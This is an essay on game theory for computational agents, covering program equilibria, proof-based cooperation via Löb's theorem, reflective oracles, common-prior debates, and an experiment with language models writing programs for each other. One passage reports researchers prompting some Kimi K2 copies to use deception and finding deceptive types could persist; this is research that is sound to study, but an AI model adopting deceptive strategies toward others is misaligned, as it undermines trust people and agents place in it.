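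*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) studies two agents that share a prior but have limited computing power. It represents an agent's power by the length of the sequence of actions the agent repeats forever. In the main example, two players each show heads or tails. The first gets 1 if they match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. Suppose the first repeats heads–tails and the second repeats heads–tails–tails. Over six rounds, every action in the first sequence meets every action in the second exactly once, and each player wins three times. The first player could win more often by always showing tails, but this would only raise its share of wins from 1/2 to 2/3. With longer sequences of slightly different lengths, the possible gain shrinks towards zero.

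If both sequences have the same length, the possible gain doesn't shrink. At least one player wins no more than half the rounds, and that player could have chosen a sequence that wins every round. Li and Deng proved that two agents of growing and nearly equal power can approach an equilibrium in every two-player game only if their power always differs slightly. If agents may also use less power than they have, one of them can always gain at least 1/3 in the matching game.

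These results depend on the agents being unable to randomise. Li and Deng justify this assumption by noting that a deterministic machine with finite memory eventually repeats itself. But an agent with a source of random numbers could show heads half the time, and two such agents would be in equilibrium whatever their computing power. If the agents can't randomise, a utility model would have to include computing power in the type, because the players' utility functions and prior are the same whether or not they can approach an equilibrium.

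## What can agents do with source code that utility functions do not allow?

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes almost no computation to solve with a utility model, but the solution is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. Agents who know only each other's utility functions and choose independently will both defect, getting 1 each instead of 2.

Source code can reveal facts that utility functions leave out. An agent's program may cooperate only with opponents that cooperate in return, or it may commit the agent to a move that the agent would otherwise take back. Two agents may also be running identical programs. An agent that knows others will read its code can also choose its program with that in mind.

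### Programs that read each other

Game theorists use *program games* to study agents that can read each other's source code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) defines a program game as one in which each player chooses a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other programs' source code and outputs an action, and the actions determine the payoffs as in the original game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

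The simplest cooperative program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, dates from the 1980s. It cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who submits any other program against it gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. CliqueBot avoids the simulation regress because it compares the two texts without running either.

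CliqueBot doesn't maximise expected utility. Oesterheld told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that programs like this just follow their source code. A utility model of the program itself would wrongly predict defection. A utility model of the person who submits it can do better if it includes programs among that person's options, but it still can't predict which program they will choose, because there are so many equilibria.

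Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 how many there are, in what game theorists call a folk theorem. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a combination of expected payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is *feasible*, meaning that the players could produce it by each choosing actions with some probabilities, independently of each other.
- It is *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets at least its *minimax* payoff, which is the most it can get when all the others do their worst to it.

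The theorem assumes that players can submit only programs that finish. To reach a given combination, the players all submit a more general version of CliqueBot. This program lists what each player should do, follows the list if everyone submitted the same program, and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. If the list has player 2 always cooperate and player 1 cooperate 60 per cent of the time, player 1 gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 and player 2 gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Player 2 does badly, but would get at most 1 by submitting another program. The arrangement holds as long as player 1 cooperates at least half the time.

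Program equilibria can also be wasteful. When two players divide $10, the minimax payoff is 0, because a player who asks for $10 leaves the other with nothing. Every division is therefore possible in a program equilibrium, and so is the outcome in which each player asks for $1 and $8 goes unclaimed. If they couldn't read each other's code, either player would gain by asking for more. Oesterheld told Filan that he has very mixed feelings about folk theorems for this reason. They show that cooperation is possible, but they also allow many terrible outcomes, and having more equilibria makes it harder for players to coordinate on one.

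CliqueBot is also fragile. Two versions will defect against each other if one contains an extra space, or if one programmer writes "if the programs match, cooperate" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect". Searching the opponent's code for particular phrases is no safer. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched for certain words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

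### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, keeps simulation but makes sure that it ends. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma has two instructions:

1. With a small probability *e*, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's code and copy what it does.

When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs another copy of the first, and so on. Each level has a chance *e* of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that choice, so both real programs cooperate.

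If *e* is 0.05, the chain averages 1/*e* = 20 levels, counting the real program and 19 simulated ones. Fewer than one chain in a hundred has more than 90 levels.

An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2*e*. It would get 2 by cooperating, so it gains nothing by defecting as long as *e* is at most 1/2. Partial defection doesn't help either, because an opponent that cooperates with probability *p* averages 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. With *e* at 0.05, this is 1.1 + 0.9*p*, so the opponent does better the more often it cooperates. The limit on *e* depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a limit of 2/3 for a version in which joint cooperation is worth 3 and exploiting a cooperator is worth 4.

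The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program's case, the earlier rounds happen only in simulation. Oesterheld uses the same method to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for a single round, and proves that the programs inherit properties of those strategies. For instance, an opponent can exploit the program only as much as it could exploit the original strategy.

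Because the program only has to run its opponent, extra spaces in the opponent's code do not affect it, and the opponent can be a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret. Filan objected that most of the computation goes into a chain of programs running each other, which achieves nothing and gets longer as *e* gets smaller. Oesterheld replied that a program could first analyse both programs' code, recognise what the chain will look like, and draw its length at random instead of running it.

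Another drawback is that the program gets only 2 from an opponent that always cooperates, when it could get 3 by defecting. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a mistake, because the opponent's owner may have chosen at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with those that cooperate with the first, the third only with those that cooperate with the second, and so on. A player that meets the first program can't tell whether the game is real or a simulation run by the second. If it is a simulation, defecting would make the second program defect in the real game.

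### Three players and shared random numbers

Random stopping fails when a program has to simulate two opponents. If each program has a 0.05 chance, *e*, of stopping before it simulates anyone, the first program starts 1.9 simulations on average. Those start 3.6 more, which start 6.9 more. The chance that the process ever ends is *e*/(1 − *e*), or about 5 per cent.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1:

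1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below *e*. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is 0, the program acts at once.
3. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, for *T* earlier rounds. It gives every simulation a shortened list, with at least the first number removed.
4. It treats the simulated actions as the history of a repeated game and chooses its own action for the next round.

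A simulated program with a shorter list gets a smaller count, so no chain of simulations can be longer than *T*. Each program also receives several rounds of history, so it can determine who defected first. Unless the programs store and reuse the result of each simulation, they repeat the same simulations so often that their average running time is infinite for small *e*. With stored results, the average is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/*e*.

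With this method, players can reach any feasible payoffs that give everyone strictly more than their minimax payoff. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer got a similar result in 2024 by giving the players a device that simulates their whole interaction and shows it to them in advance. With probability 1 − *e*, the simulated players also have such a device, and the same is true at each further level of simulation.

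If the programs don't share random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate tries to run off with more, that pirate gets 14, unless both others have hired lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program uses private random numbers to defect with probability 3/4, and acts the same in every round of any one simulation. Each of the other two pirates then sees it defect in simulation with probability at most 3/4, independently of what the other sees and of what the first pirate really does. So when the first pirate defects, both others have lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and it gets an average of at least 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 14 = 11.2. When it cooperates, it gets at least 9.4. Its overall average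 is 10.75, which is better than the 10 it would get by always cooperating. If the others punish it by defecting instead, it still gets 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared random numbers, no program that uses the others' code only by running it can keep all three pirates cooperating, as long as the programs halt whatever the others do. CliqueBot's method would work here because comparing the texts always reveals an altered program, whereas running it reveals only some of what it might do.

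### Checking before trusting

In some games only one player needs to predict the other. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. A utility model predicts that player 2 would keep the money, so player 1 doesn't send it. Player 1 ends up with $3 and player 2 with nothing, though both would prefer $4 and $2.

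Suppose player 1's program can simulate player 2's and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4. One simulation is not enough. If player 2's program is greedy with probability *g*, it passes the check with probability 1 − *g* and then gets 2 + 4*g* dollars on average, so being greedy a quarter of the time raises its expected payoff from $2 to $2.25. Cooper and colleagues therefore have player 1 simulate twice, with separate random numbers, and send the money only if both simulations return the $4. Player 2's expected payoff is then (1 − *g*)² × (2 + 4*g*) dollars, which is highest when *g* is 0.

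In 2023, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. Suppose that player 1 can pay $0.30 to learn what player 2 will do. Player 1 can't do this every time in equilibrium, because player 2 would then always return the money and the checks would be a waste. In one equilibrium, player 1 checks two thirds of the time and otherwise sends the money without checking, while player 2 returns it 90 per cent of the time. Player 1 gets $3.60 on average and player 2 gets $2. Player 1 needs player 2's utility function to work out how often to check, so this equilibrium uses both kinds of model. The old outcome, in which player 1 keeps the money, is still an equilibrium, because checking a player who is certain to be greedy costs $0.30 and gains nothing.

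### Proving instead of simulating

A program can sometimes prove what another will do without running it, just as we can prove that two programs will run each other forever without waiting to see. Barasz and colleagues use this idea in a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can describe programs because numbers can encode source code.

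Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other cooperates before it will do so. They can find these proofs because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for a statement *P*, it also proves *P* itself.

This doesn't make every statement provable, because Peano arithmetic can't prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for every statement *P*, even though we expect provable statements to be true. If *P* is "0 = 1", such a proof would show that Peano arithmetic never proves a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic can't show this about itself unless it is contradictory.

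The theorem has a short proof:

1. Construct a statement *S* that is equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P* is true". Statements can refer to themselves in this way for the same reason that a program can contain its own description.
2. Suppose that *S* is provable. Then "*S* is provable" is also provable. Combining the two gives a proof of *P*.
3. We assumed that if *P* is provable, it is true. So if *S* is provable, *P* is true.
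4. That conclusion is *S*, so we have now proved *S*. Since *S* is provable, *P* is true.

Peano arithmetic can carry out all of these steps, so it proves *P*.

Now let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let *B* be the statement that the second cooperates with the first:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*, so if *A* is provable, *B* is true. In the same way, if *B* is provable, *A* is true.
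2. If both are provable, both are therefore true.
3. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "*A* and *B*".

Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Nothing loops, because neither program runs the other.

Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. If we swapped the two actions in FairBot's code, the program would search for a proof that its opponent defects, and two copies would prove that they both defect. The designer has to choose which outcome the program tries to prove.

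FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two FairBots still cooperate if each checks every proof up to a large enough length. The two lengths don't have to be equal.

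Like the random-stopping program, FairBot cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof may use the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions. Without the axiom, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot defects against such a program, because FairBot would cooperate if it found a false proof that the program cooperates, and Peano arithmetic alone can't rule out false proofs.

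The table gives each program's expected utility in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with *e* at 0.05:

| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a copy | Against FairBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Random stopping | 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

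The random-stopping program and FairBot cooperate with each other, although their designers used quite different methods. Oesterheld proved this by noting that the random-stopping program cooperates whenever FairBot does, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates anyway. Löb's theorem then applies as it does to two FairBots. The random-stopping program occasionally cooperates even with a defector, so PrudentBot needs a small change. It has to accept a proof that its opponent defects against a defector with a probability of at least 0.95, or some lower threshold.

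The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network. FairBot would search for a proof that the network cooperates, find none and defect, even if the network was going to cooperate. Filan suggests treating the proofs as an idealisation of the good reasons agents have to believe things about each other, but it isn't clear that anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

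### Utility maximisers who know each other's code

CliqueBot, FairBot and the random-stopping program all follow fixed rules about when to cooperate. Fallenstein and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility and know each other's code. They gave the agents an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. An agent can ask it whether a program returns 1 with a probability above some number, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability exactly equals the number, in which case it may answer at random.

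This exception prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if it answers "yes" half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the exception allows either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

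An agent with two options can find the better one by asking the oracle a single question. In the stag hunt, with the utilities divided by 3 so that they run from 0 to 1, hunting stag is worth *q* if the other hunter hunts stag with probability *q*, and hunting hare is worth 2/3. The agent writes a program that simulates the hunt, including the other hunter's code, and returns 1 with probability (*q* − 2/3 + 1)/2. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, which is true exactly when stag is better, and hunts stag if the answer is "yes". The simulation always finishes because the other hunter's code also consists of one question to the oracle.

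Since each hunter makes the best response to the other, they play a Nash equilibrium. Depending on the oracle, both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 2/3. Fallenstein and colleagues proved the general result that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it.

Here the code model and the utility model lead to the same predictions. The hunters know each other's complete code, but this only lets them reach equilibria that we could have calculated from their utility functions. Their utility functions and their own code don't determine which equilibrium they play, because that depends on the oracle.

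In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents of this kind defect because each compares its two actions while treating the other's action as fixed, which philosophers call *causal decision theory*. Reading the opponent's code is therefore not enough to produce cooperation. FairBot gets its opponent to cooperate because FairBot's action depends on the opponent's, and the opponent's designer knows this.

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but some can approximate one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes *limit-computable* strategies based on these oracles. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though the program can't tell when it has settled. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know what game they are playing.

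### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can also treat its own choice as evidence about what the other will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent assigns probabilities to complete universes that include the agent itself. If it thinks it is in a universe with a similar agent, learning what it is about to do tells it something about the other agent.

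Suppose an agent believes that the other agent will make the same choice as itself with probability *r*, whichever choice that is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is then worth 2*r*, and defecting is worth *r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*. The agent cooperates if *r* is above three quarters, so it cooperates with an exact copy, for which *r* is 1. This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the other agent's choice, so the agent should defect even against its copy.

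An agent can't determine *r* from the other agent's utility function. Agents with the same kind of utility function may run unrelated programs, and copies of one program may serve owners with opposed interests. An agent that could read the other's code would immediately recognize an exact copy of itself, but Meulemans and colleagues don't assume that agents can do this. Their agents learn how similar they are from what they observe.

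The agents begin with a prior that gives simpler universes more probability. This makes similar agents more likely from the start, because the features they share need to be described only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the others'.

The result requires each agent's prior to give the true universe some probability. Demski and Garrabrant warned that this might be inconsistent when the universe contains other agents that reason the same way. Adding the missing agents to the prior doesn't solve the problem, because each addition changes what the agents do, which creates new agents that the prior leaves out. Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that can consistently consider universes containing agents that use the same predictor,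 and prove that it exists. They present it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Like those oracles, it is an ideal for studying what agents could achieve, and it can't be run on a real computer.

### Language models that write programs

Language models can now write programs for these games and read each other's. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such code. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

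The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Reasoning step by step helped the weaker models greatly, taking Mistral Small from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. These models were from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the question was fairly easy, since the opponent never changed its behaviour.

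In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code, and after every ten-round match each copy could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximise their own score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

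The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. Another model acting as judge found that only about 10 per cent of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one, so the models were still responding to each other. They now did the analysis themselves between matches instead of leaving it to their programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their programs became simpler and mostly turned into versions of tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves.

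The models also played a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and lose points when the opponent takes coins of their colour. One model wrote a program that listed its possible moves, assumed the opponent would reply with whatever move looked best at that moment, and chose accordingly. The program used a simple utility model of the opponent, although it could have run the opponent's code instead.

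The cooperative models lost a few points to the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In the coin game, the models that simply maximised their own score always won.

These results are weak evidence about one-shot program games, because players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can sustain cooperation without seeing any code. The experiment also gave every program its opponent's full source code. Oesterheld told Filan that agents will usually see less in practice. For instance, the owner of a trading program keeps its code secret, and someone who sends a language model to negotiate might reveal its instructions but not its weights. Oesterheld thinks that seeing less could help, because it may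 leave the players with fewer equilibria to choose from. In one version he has studied, the players learn only how similar their programs are, and under some conditions all the new equilibria are good.

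## Where does a shared prior come from, and what if it is not shared?

Agents that can't read each other's code can still predict each other if they share a prior, but something has to give them the same one. In the contribution game, both agents simply knew that costs were uniform on 0 to 2. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether rational agents would share a prior and about how much anyone can predict if they don't.

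### The case for a shared prior

According to *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016), Harsanyi thought that perfectly rational people with the same information would assign the same probabilities. On this view, which economists call the Harsanyi doctrine, such people would hold different beliefs only if they had different information.

Aumann defended the assumption of a shared prior in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). He asked why economists let everyone have their own utility function but hardly ever their own probabilities, and answered that tastes are personal in a way that probabilities are not. We can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what we should like. We also criticise people for letting what they want affect what they expect. He concluded that people who have always received exactly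 the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

He also argued that theorists can predict very little without a shared prior. In his example, the column player pays the row player these amounts:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee getting at least 1 by choosing Top, and the column player can guarantee losing no more than 1 by choosing Left. If they share a prior and their rationality is common knowledge, they make those choices. But suppose both avoid them. The row player thinks they will land on a 9 two thirds of the time, and the column player thinks they will land on a −9 two thirds of the time. Each then expects to gain 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, while the row player would expect only 2 from Top and the column player only 2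 from Left. Both are therefore making a best response to their beliefs, and both expect to gain in a zero-sum game.

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that anything can happen once priors differ. Aumann's own example supports the objection. The row player prefers Middle or Bottom to Top only if she assigns a probability of at least 11/18 to landing on a 9, and the column player must assign it at most 7/18. If we knew that their priors for landing on a 9 differed by less than 0.22, we could rule out this pattern of play.

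### Public disagreement

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior, and the probabilities they now give to some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. The two firms in the price war show roughly why. A low-cost firm 1 gives probability 0.8 to firm 2 having low costs, while firm 2 knows its own costs and might give probability 1. Once firm 2 truthfully announces that probability, firm 1 can work out what firm 2 has seen, so it moves to 1 as well.

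Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, used this theorem to argue against the assumption. People who seem rational disagree in public all the time, so a theory that rules this out will miss important features of the world. According to Hédoin, Morris also found that most defences of the assumption were merely pragmatic. Theorists worry that if priors can vary, they could explain any behaviour by choosing the right ones. But they already let utility functions vary, and they could do much the same with those.

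Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that Aumann's proof needs more than a shared prior, including common knowledge of which prior the two people share. Lederman constructs cases where this condition fails and two people with the same prior openly disagree. Scientists with the same training might be in this position.

This is a good answer to Morris, but it doesn't much help anyone who wants to use a utility model. The agents in the contribution game work out the threshold of 2/3 by reasoning about each other's beliefs, which they couldn't do if they had the same prior without knowing it.

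### Gul's objection and Aumann's reply

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, asked what the prior is supposed to describe. It may describe beliefs the players actually held at an earlier time, before they learned anything private, in which case a theorist has to explain why they all held the same ones. Or there may have been no such time, and the players have only their present beliefs about the world and each other. The prior is then just a compact notation for those beliefs, and it is hard to say what we would be assuming about the players by giving them all the same one.

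Aumann answered in 1998 that the earlier time can be hypothetical. As Hédoin presents it, the argument has three steps:

1. Imagine taking away everything the players have learned privately, so that they all have the same information.
2. Assume that players with the same information assign the same probabilities. They now all hold one distribution.
3. Give each player's private information back, and assume that everyone updates by Bayes' rule.

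The players' present beliefs are then exactly those that the distribution in step 2 would produce, so it is a shared prior.

Hédoin objects that step 2 restates the disputed assumption, and I think that is right. The argument answers half of Gul's complaint by giving the prior a meaning even if nobody ever held it, but it gives a doubter no new reason to believe that the priors match. Aumann also saw no evidence that people could have different priors and know it. Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample, though bettors rarely have exactly the same information.

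Another argument starts from how agents get their priors. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg, in *Common Priors*, remark that it would be very strange if rational beliefs depended on arbitrary starting features of an agent. Suppose I learn that I am optimistic only because of a gene I had an even chance of inheriting. It is then hard to see why I should trust my optimism over my brother's pessimism. Hanson (2006) points out that standard models cannot represent this kind of doubt because they treat every agent's prior as common knowledge. He argues that agents can reasonably keep different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from. For example, an agent might think its own prior came from a more reliable process.

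### Beliefs that no shared prior could produce

Some combinations of beliefs don't fit any shared prior, and the example of the two firms can be used to show how to test for this. A low-cost firm gives probability 0.8 to its rival having low costs, which is odds of 4 to 1. A high-cost firm gives it 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. A firm's odds are therefore 16 times higher when its own costs are low. Any shared prior R∗ makes this ratio the same for both firms, so if their ratios differ, no shared prior fits their beliefs. For each firm, the ratio equals the product of the two entries in the table of R∗ where the firms' costs match, divided by the product of the two where they differ. Here that is (0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 16.

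If a high-cost firm 2 gives probability 0.3 instead of 0.2 and all the other beliefs stay the same, firm 2's ratio falls to about 9.3 while firm 1's stays at 16. No R∗ could then have produced both firms' beliefs.

The firms' beliefs consist of four numbers, but R∗ has only three that can vary freely, because its entries add up to 1. A shared prior therefore can't produce every combination of beliefs. Nyarko (2010) proved that in general the combinations it can produce have measure zero, so beliefs drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never fit a shared prior. The mismatch grows with the number of players. With ten players and two types each, the beliefs contain 10,220 free numbers and R∗ only 1,023. Agents who learned from the same statistics may still share a prior, because their beliefs weren't drawn at random.

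Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, proved that when beliefs fit a shared prior, that prior is essentially unique. He advised theorists to use a model with a shared prior unless they had a special reason not to. One reason is that beliefs can seem inconsistent only because the model omits some of the players' information. Firm 2, for example, might give probability 0.3 because it has read a market report that the theorist left out of its type. Adding such reports to the types may reveal a shared prior over the larger set of types.

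If the players' beliefs really are inconsistent, Harsanyi's theory still applies in an extended form. No single opening lottery can represent the game, but each type still has probabilities for the other players' types, and a Bayesian equilibrium only requires each type to choose its best response given its own probabilities. But the modeller has to specify each type's beliefs separately, and the players have to know them all.

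### Simplicity and the choice of machine

Harsanyi hoped that ideal reasoners could arrive at the same prior just by thinking, and Hédoin lists simplicity among the criteria Harsanyi proposed. The universal prior described earlier makes simplicity precise by treating each hypothesis as a program. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is *n* bits long, the hypothesis gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The same method works for utility functions, since each can be written as a program that takes an outcome and returns a number. Agents can only approximate this prior, but they wouldn't need to meet or exchange messages to agree on it.

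However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so two agents can follow the same rule with the same information and still have different priors. The language is set by the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose that on agent A's reference machine, "costs run from 0 to 2" takes 10 bits and "costs run from 0 to 1" takes 12, while on agent B's the lengths are swapped. If these are the only hypotheses, A gives the wider range a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.2. For any hypothesis, we could even build a reference machine that runs it from a one-bit program.

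The *invariance theorem* limits how far such priors can differ. Agent A's machine can run any program written for B's machine if it first loads an interpreter, a program that translates B's code for A's machine. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, each hypothesis needs at most *c* more bits on A's machine than on B's, so A gives it at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight that B does. An interpreter for A's programs on B's machine gives the same kind of limit in the other direction.

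The limit is the same for every hypothesis, however complex, but it is very loose. Even a 100-byte interpreter, which is 800 bits long, allows a factor of more than 10²⁴⁰. Two ordinary programming languages might differ much less on the hypotheses that matter in a particular game, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Evidence helps, though more slowly than one might expect. A cost below 1 is twice as likely if costs run from 0 to 1, so each one that A and B observe halves their odds on the wider range:

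| Costs observed, all below 1 | A's probability for 0 to 2 | B's probability for 0 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |

A's odds remain 16 times B's, and the probabilities get close only because the evidence eventually outweighs both priors. The choice of reference machine therefore matters most when agents share little evidence, which is also when they most need a shared prior.

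Another problem, which Hédoin identifies, is that such criteria help predict people only if those people use them too. Suppose Ann chooses her prior by simplicity and wants to predict Bob. What Bob does depends on his own prior, so her criterion helps only if he also chose by simplicity, and she has to know his reference machine. Many machines would serve equally well if everyone used the same one, so choosing a machine is itself a coordination game with many equilibria.

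Hédoin suggests that shared priors might come from belonging to the same community and knowing it. He also describes a substitute for the prior, which he calls symmetric reasoning. For example, drivers who see a red light all conclude that cross traffic will go, and each expects the others to conclude the same. Hédoin proved that players who reason alike can be modelled as if they had a shared prior, even if none of them holds prior beliefs about what the players will do. But then we have to explain where their common way of reasoning comes from, instead of where the prior comes from.

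### Two agents who wrongly think they share a prior

In the contribution game, suppose the agents' costs really are uniform on 0 to 2. Agent 1 believes this. Agent 2 believes that they are uniform on 0 to 1. Each thinks that the other has the same prior as itself, and each uses the threshold from the equilibrium that treats both agents equally:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs it believes in | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
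| Threshold it uses | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Its predicted chance that the other pays | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Real chance that the other pays | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Agent 1 is right about the costs but wrongly assumes that agent 2 uses a threshold of 2/3. Agent 2 is wrong about both the costs and agent 1. Both agents are rational, and each knows exactly how the other's utility depends on its cost, yet each expects too much of the other. As a result, the project goes ahead half the time instead of five times in nine.

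Agent 1 suffers more from agent 2's mistake than agent 2 does. If both used a threshold of 2/3, each would have an expected utility of 0.444. With these thresholds, agent 2 gets 0.438 and agent 1 only 0.389. Agent 1 gets less help because agent 2 contributes less often than it should, but agent 2 loses little because it avoids the cost whenever it doesn't contribute.

Half the time, agent 2 will find that its own cost is above 1, an outcome to which its prior gave zero probability. This shows agent 2 that its prior is wrong but doesn't change what it does, because no rational agent would incur a cost above 1 anyway.

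Different priors alone don't cause the false predictions. If agent 1 knew what agent 2 believed, it would predict the real chance of 1/4 and raise its threshold to 3/4. It would gain only about 0.002, because most of its loss comes from agent 2's actions, not from mispredicting them. In a game where coordination matters more, a wrong prediction could cause a much larger loss.

### Agreement up to a high level

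Two agents might share a prior, know that they share it, know that they know this, and so on up to some high but finite level. In some games this works as well as common knowledge, but in others it does not help at all.

The players in Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game (1989) never join the venture, however many messages get through. This is true even if each message has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting lost, instead of the 1 in 2 chance in the version described earlier. A player 2 who has received nothing is then 99 per cent sure that the state is bad, and stays out. A player 1 who has heard nothing back compares the chance that its own message got lost (0.01) with the chance that the reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly larger, so the probability that player 2 will join is below 0.5, and player 1 needs it to be at least 0.6 to make joining worthwhile. The same reasoning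 applies to every later message.

In the good state, the computers send 100 messages on average before one gets lost. The players still stay out, although each would get 0.4 if both joined.

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that this problem is very general. Their theorem, as Manea states it, requires a rich set of possible states, meaning that every action is strictly best in some state whatever the others do. If an action survives repeated removal for some type, then for any number of levels we choose, there is another type whose beliefs match the first type's up to that level but for whom only that action survives.

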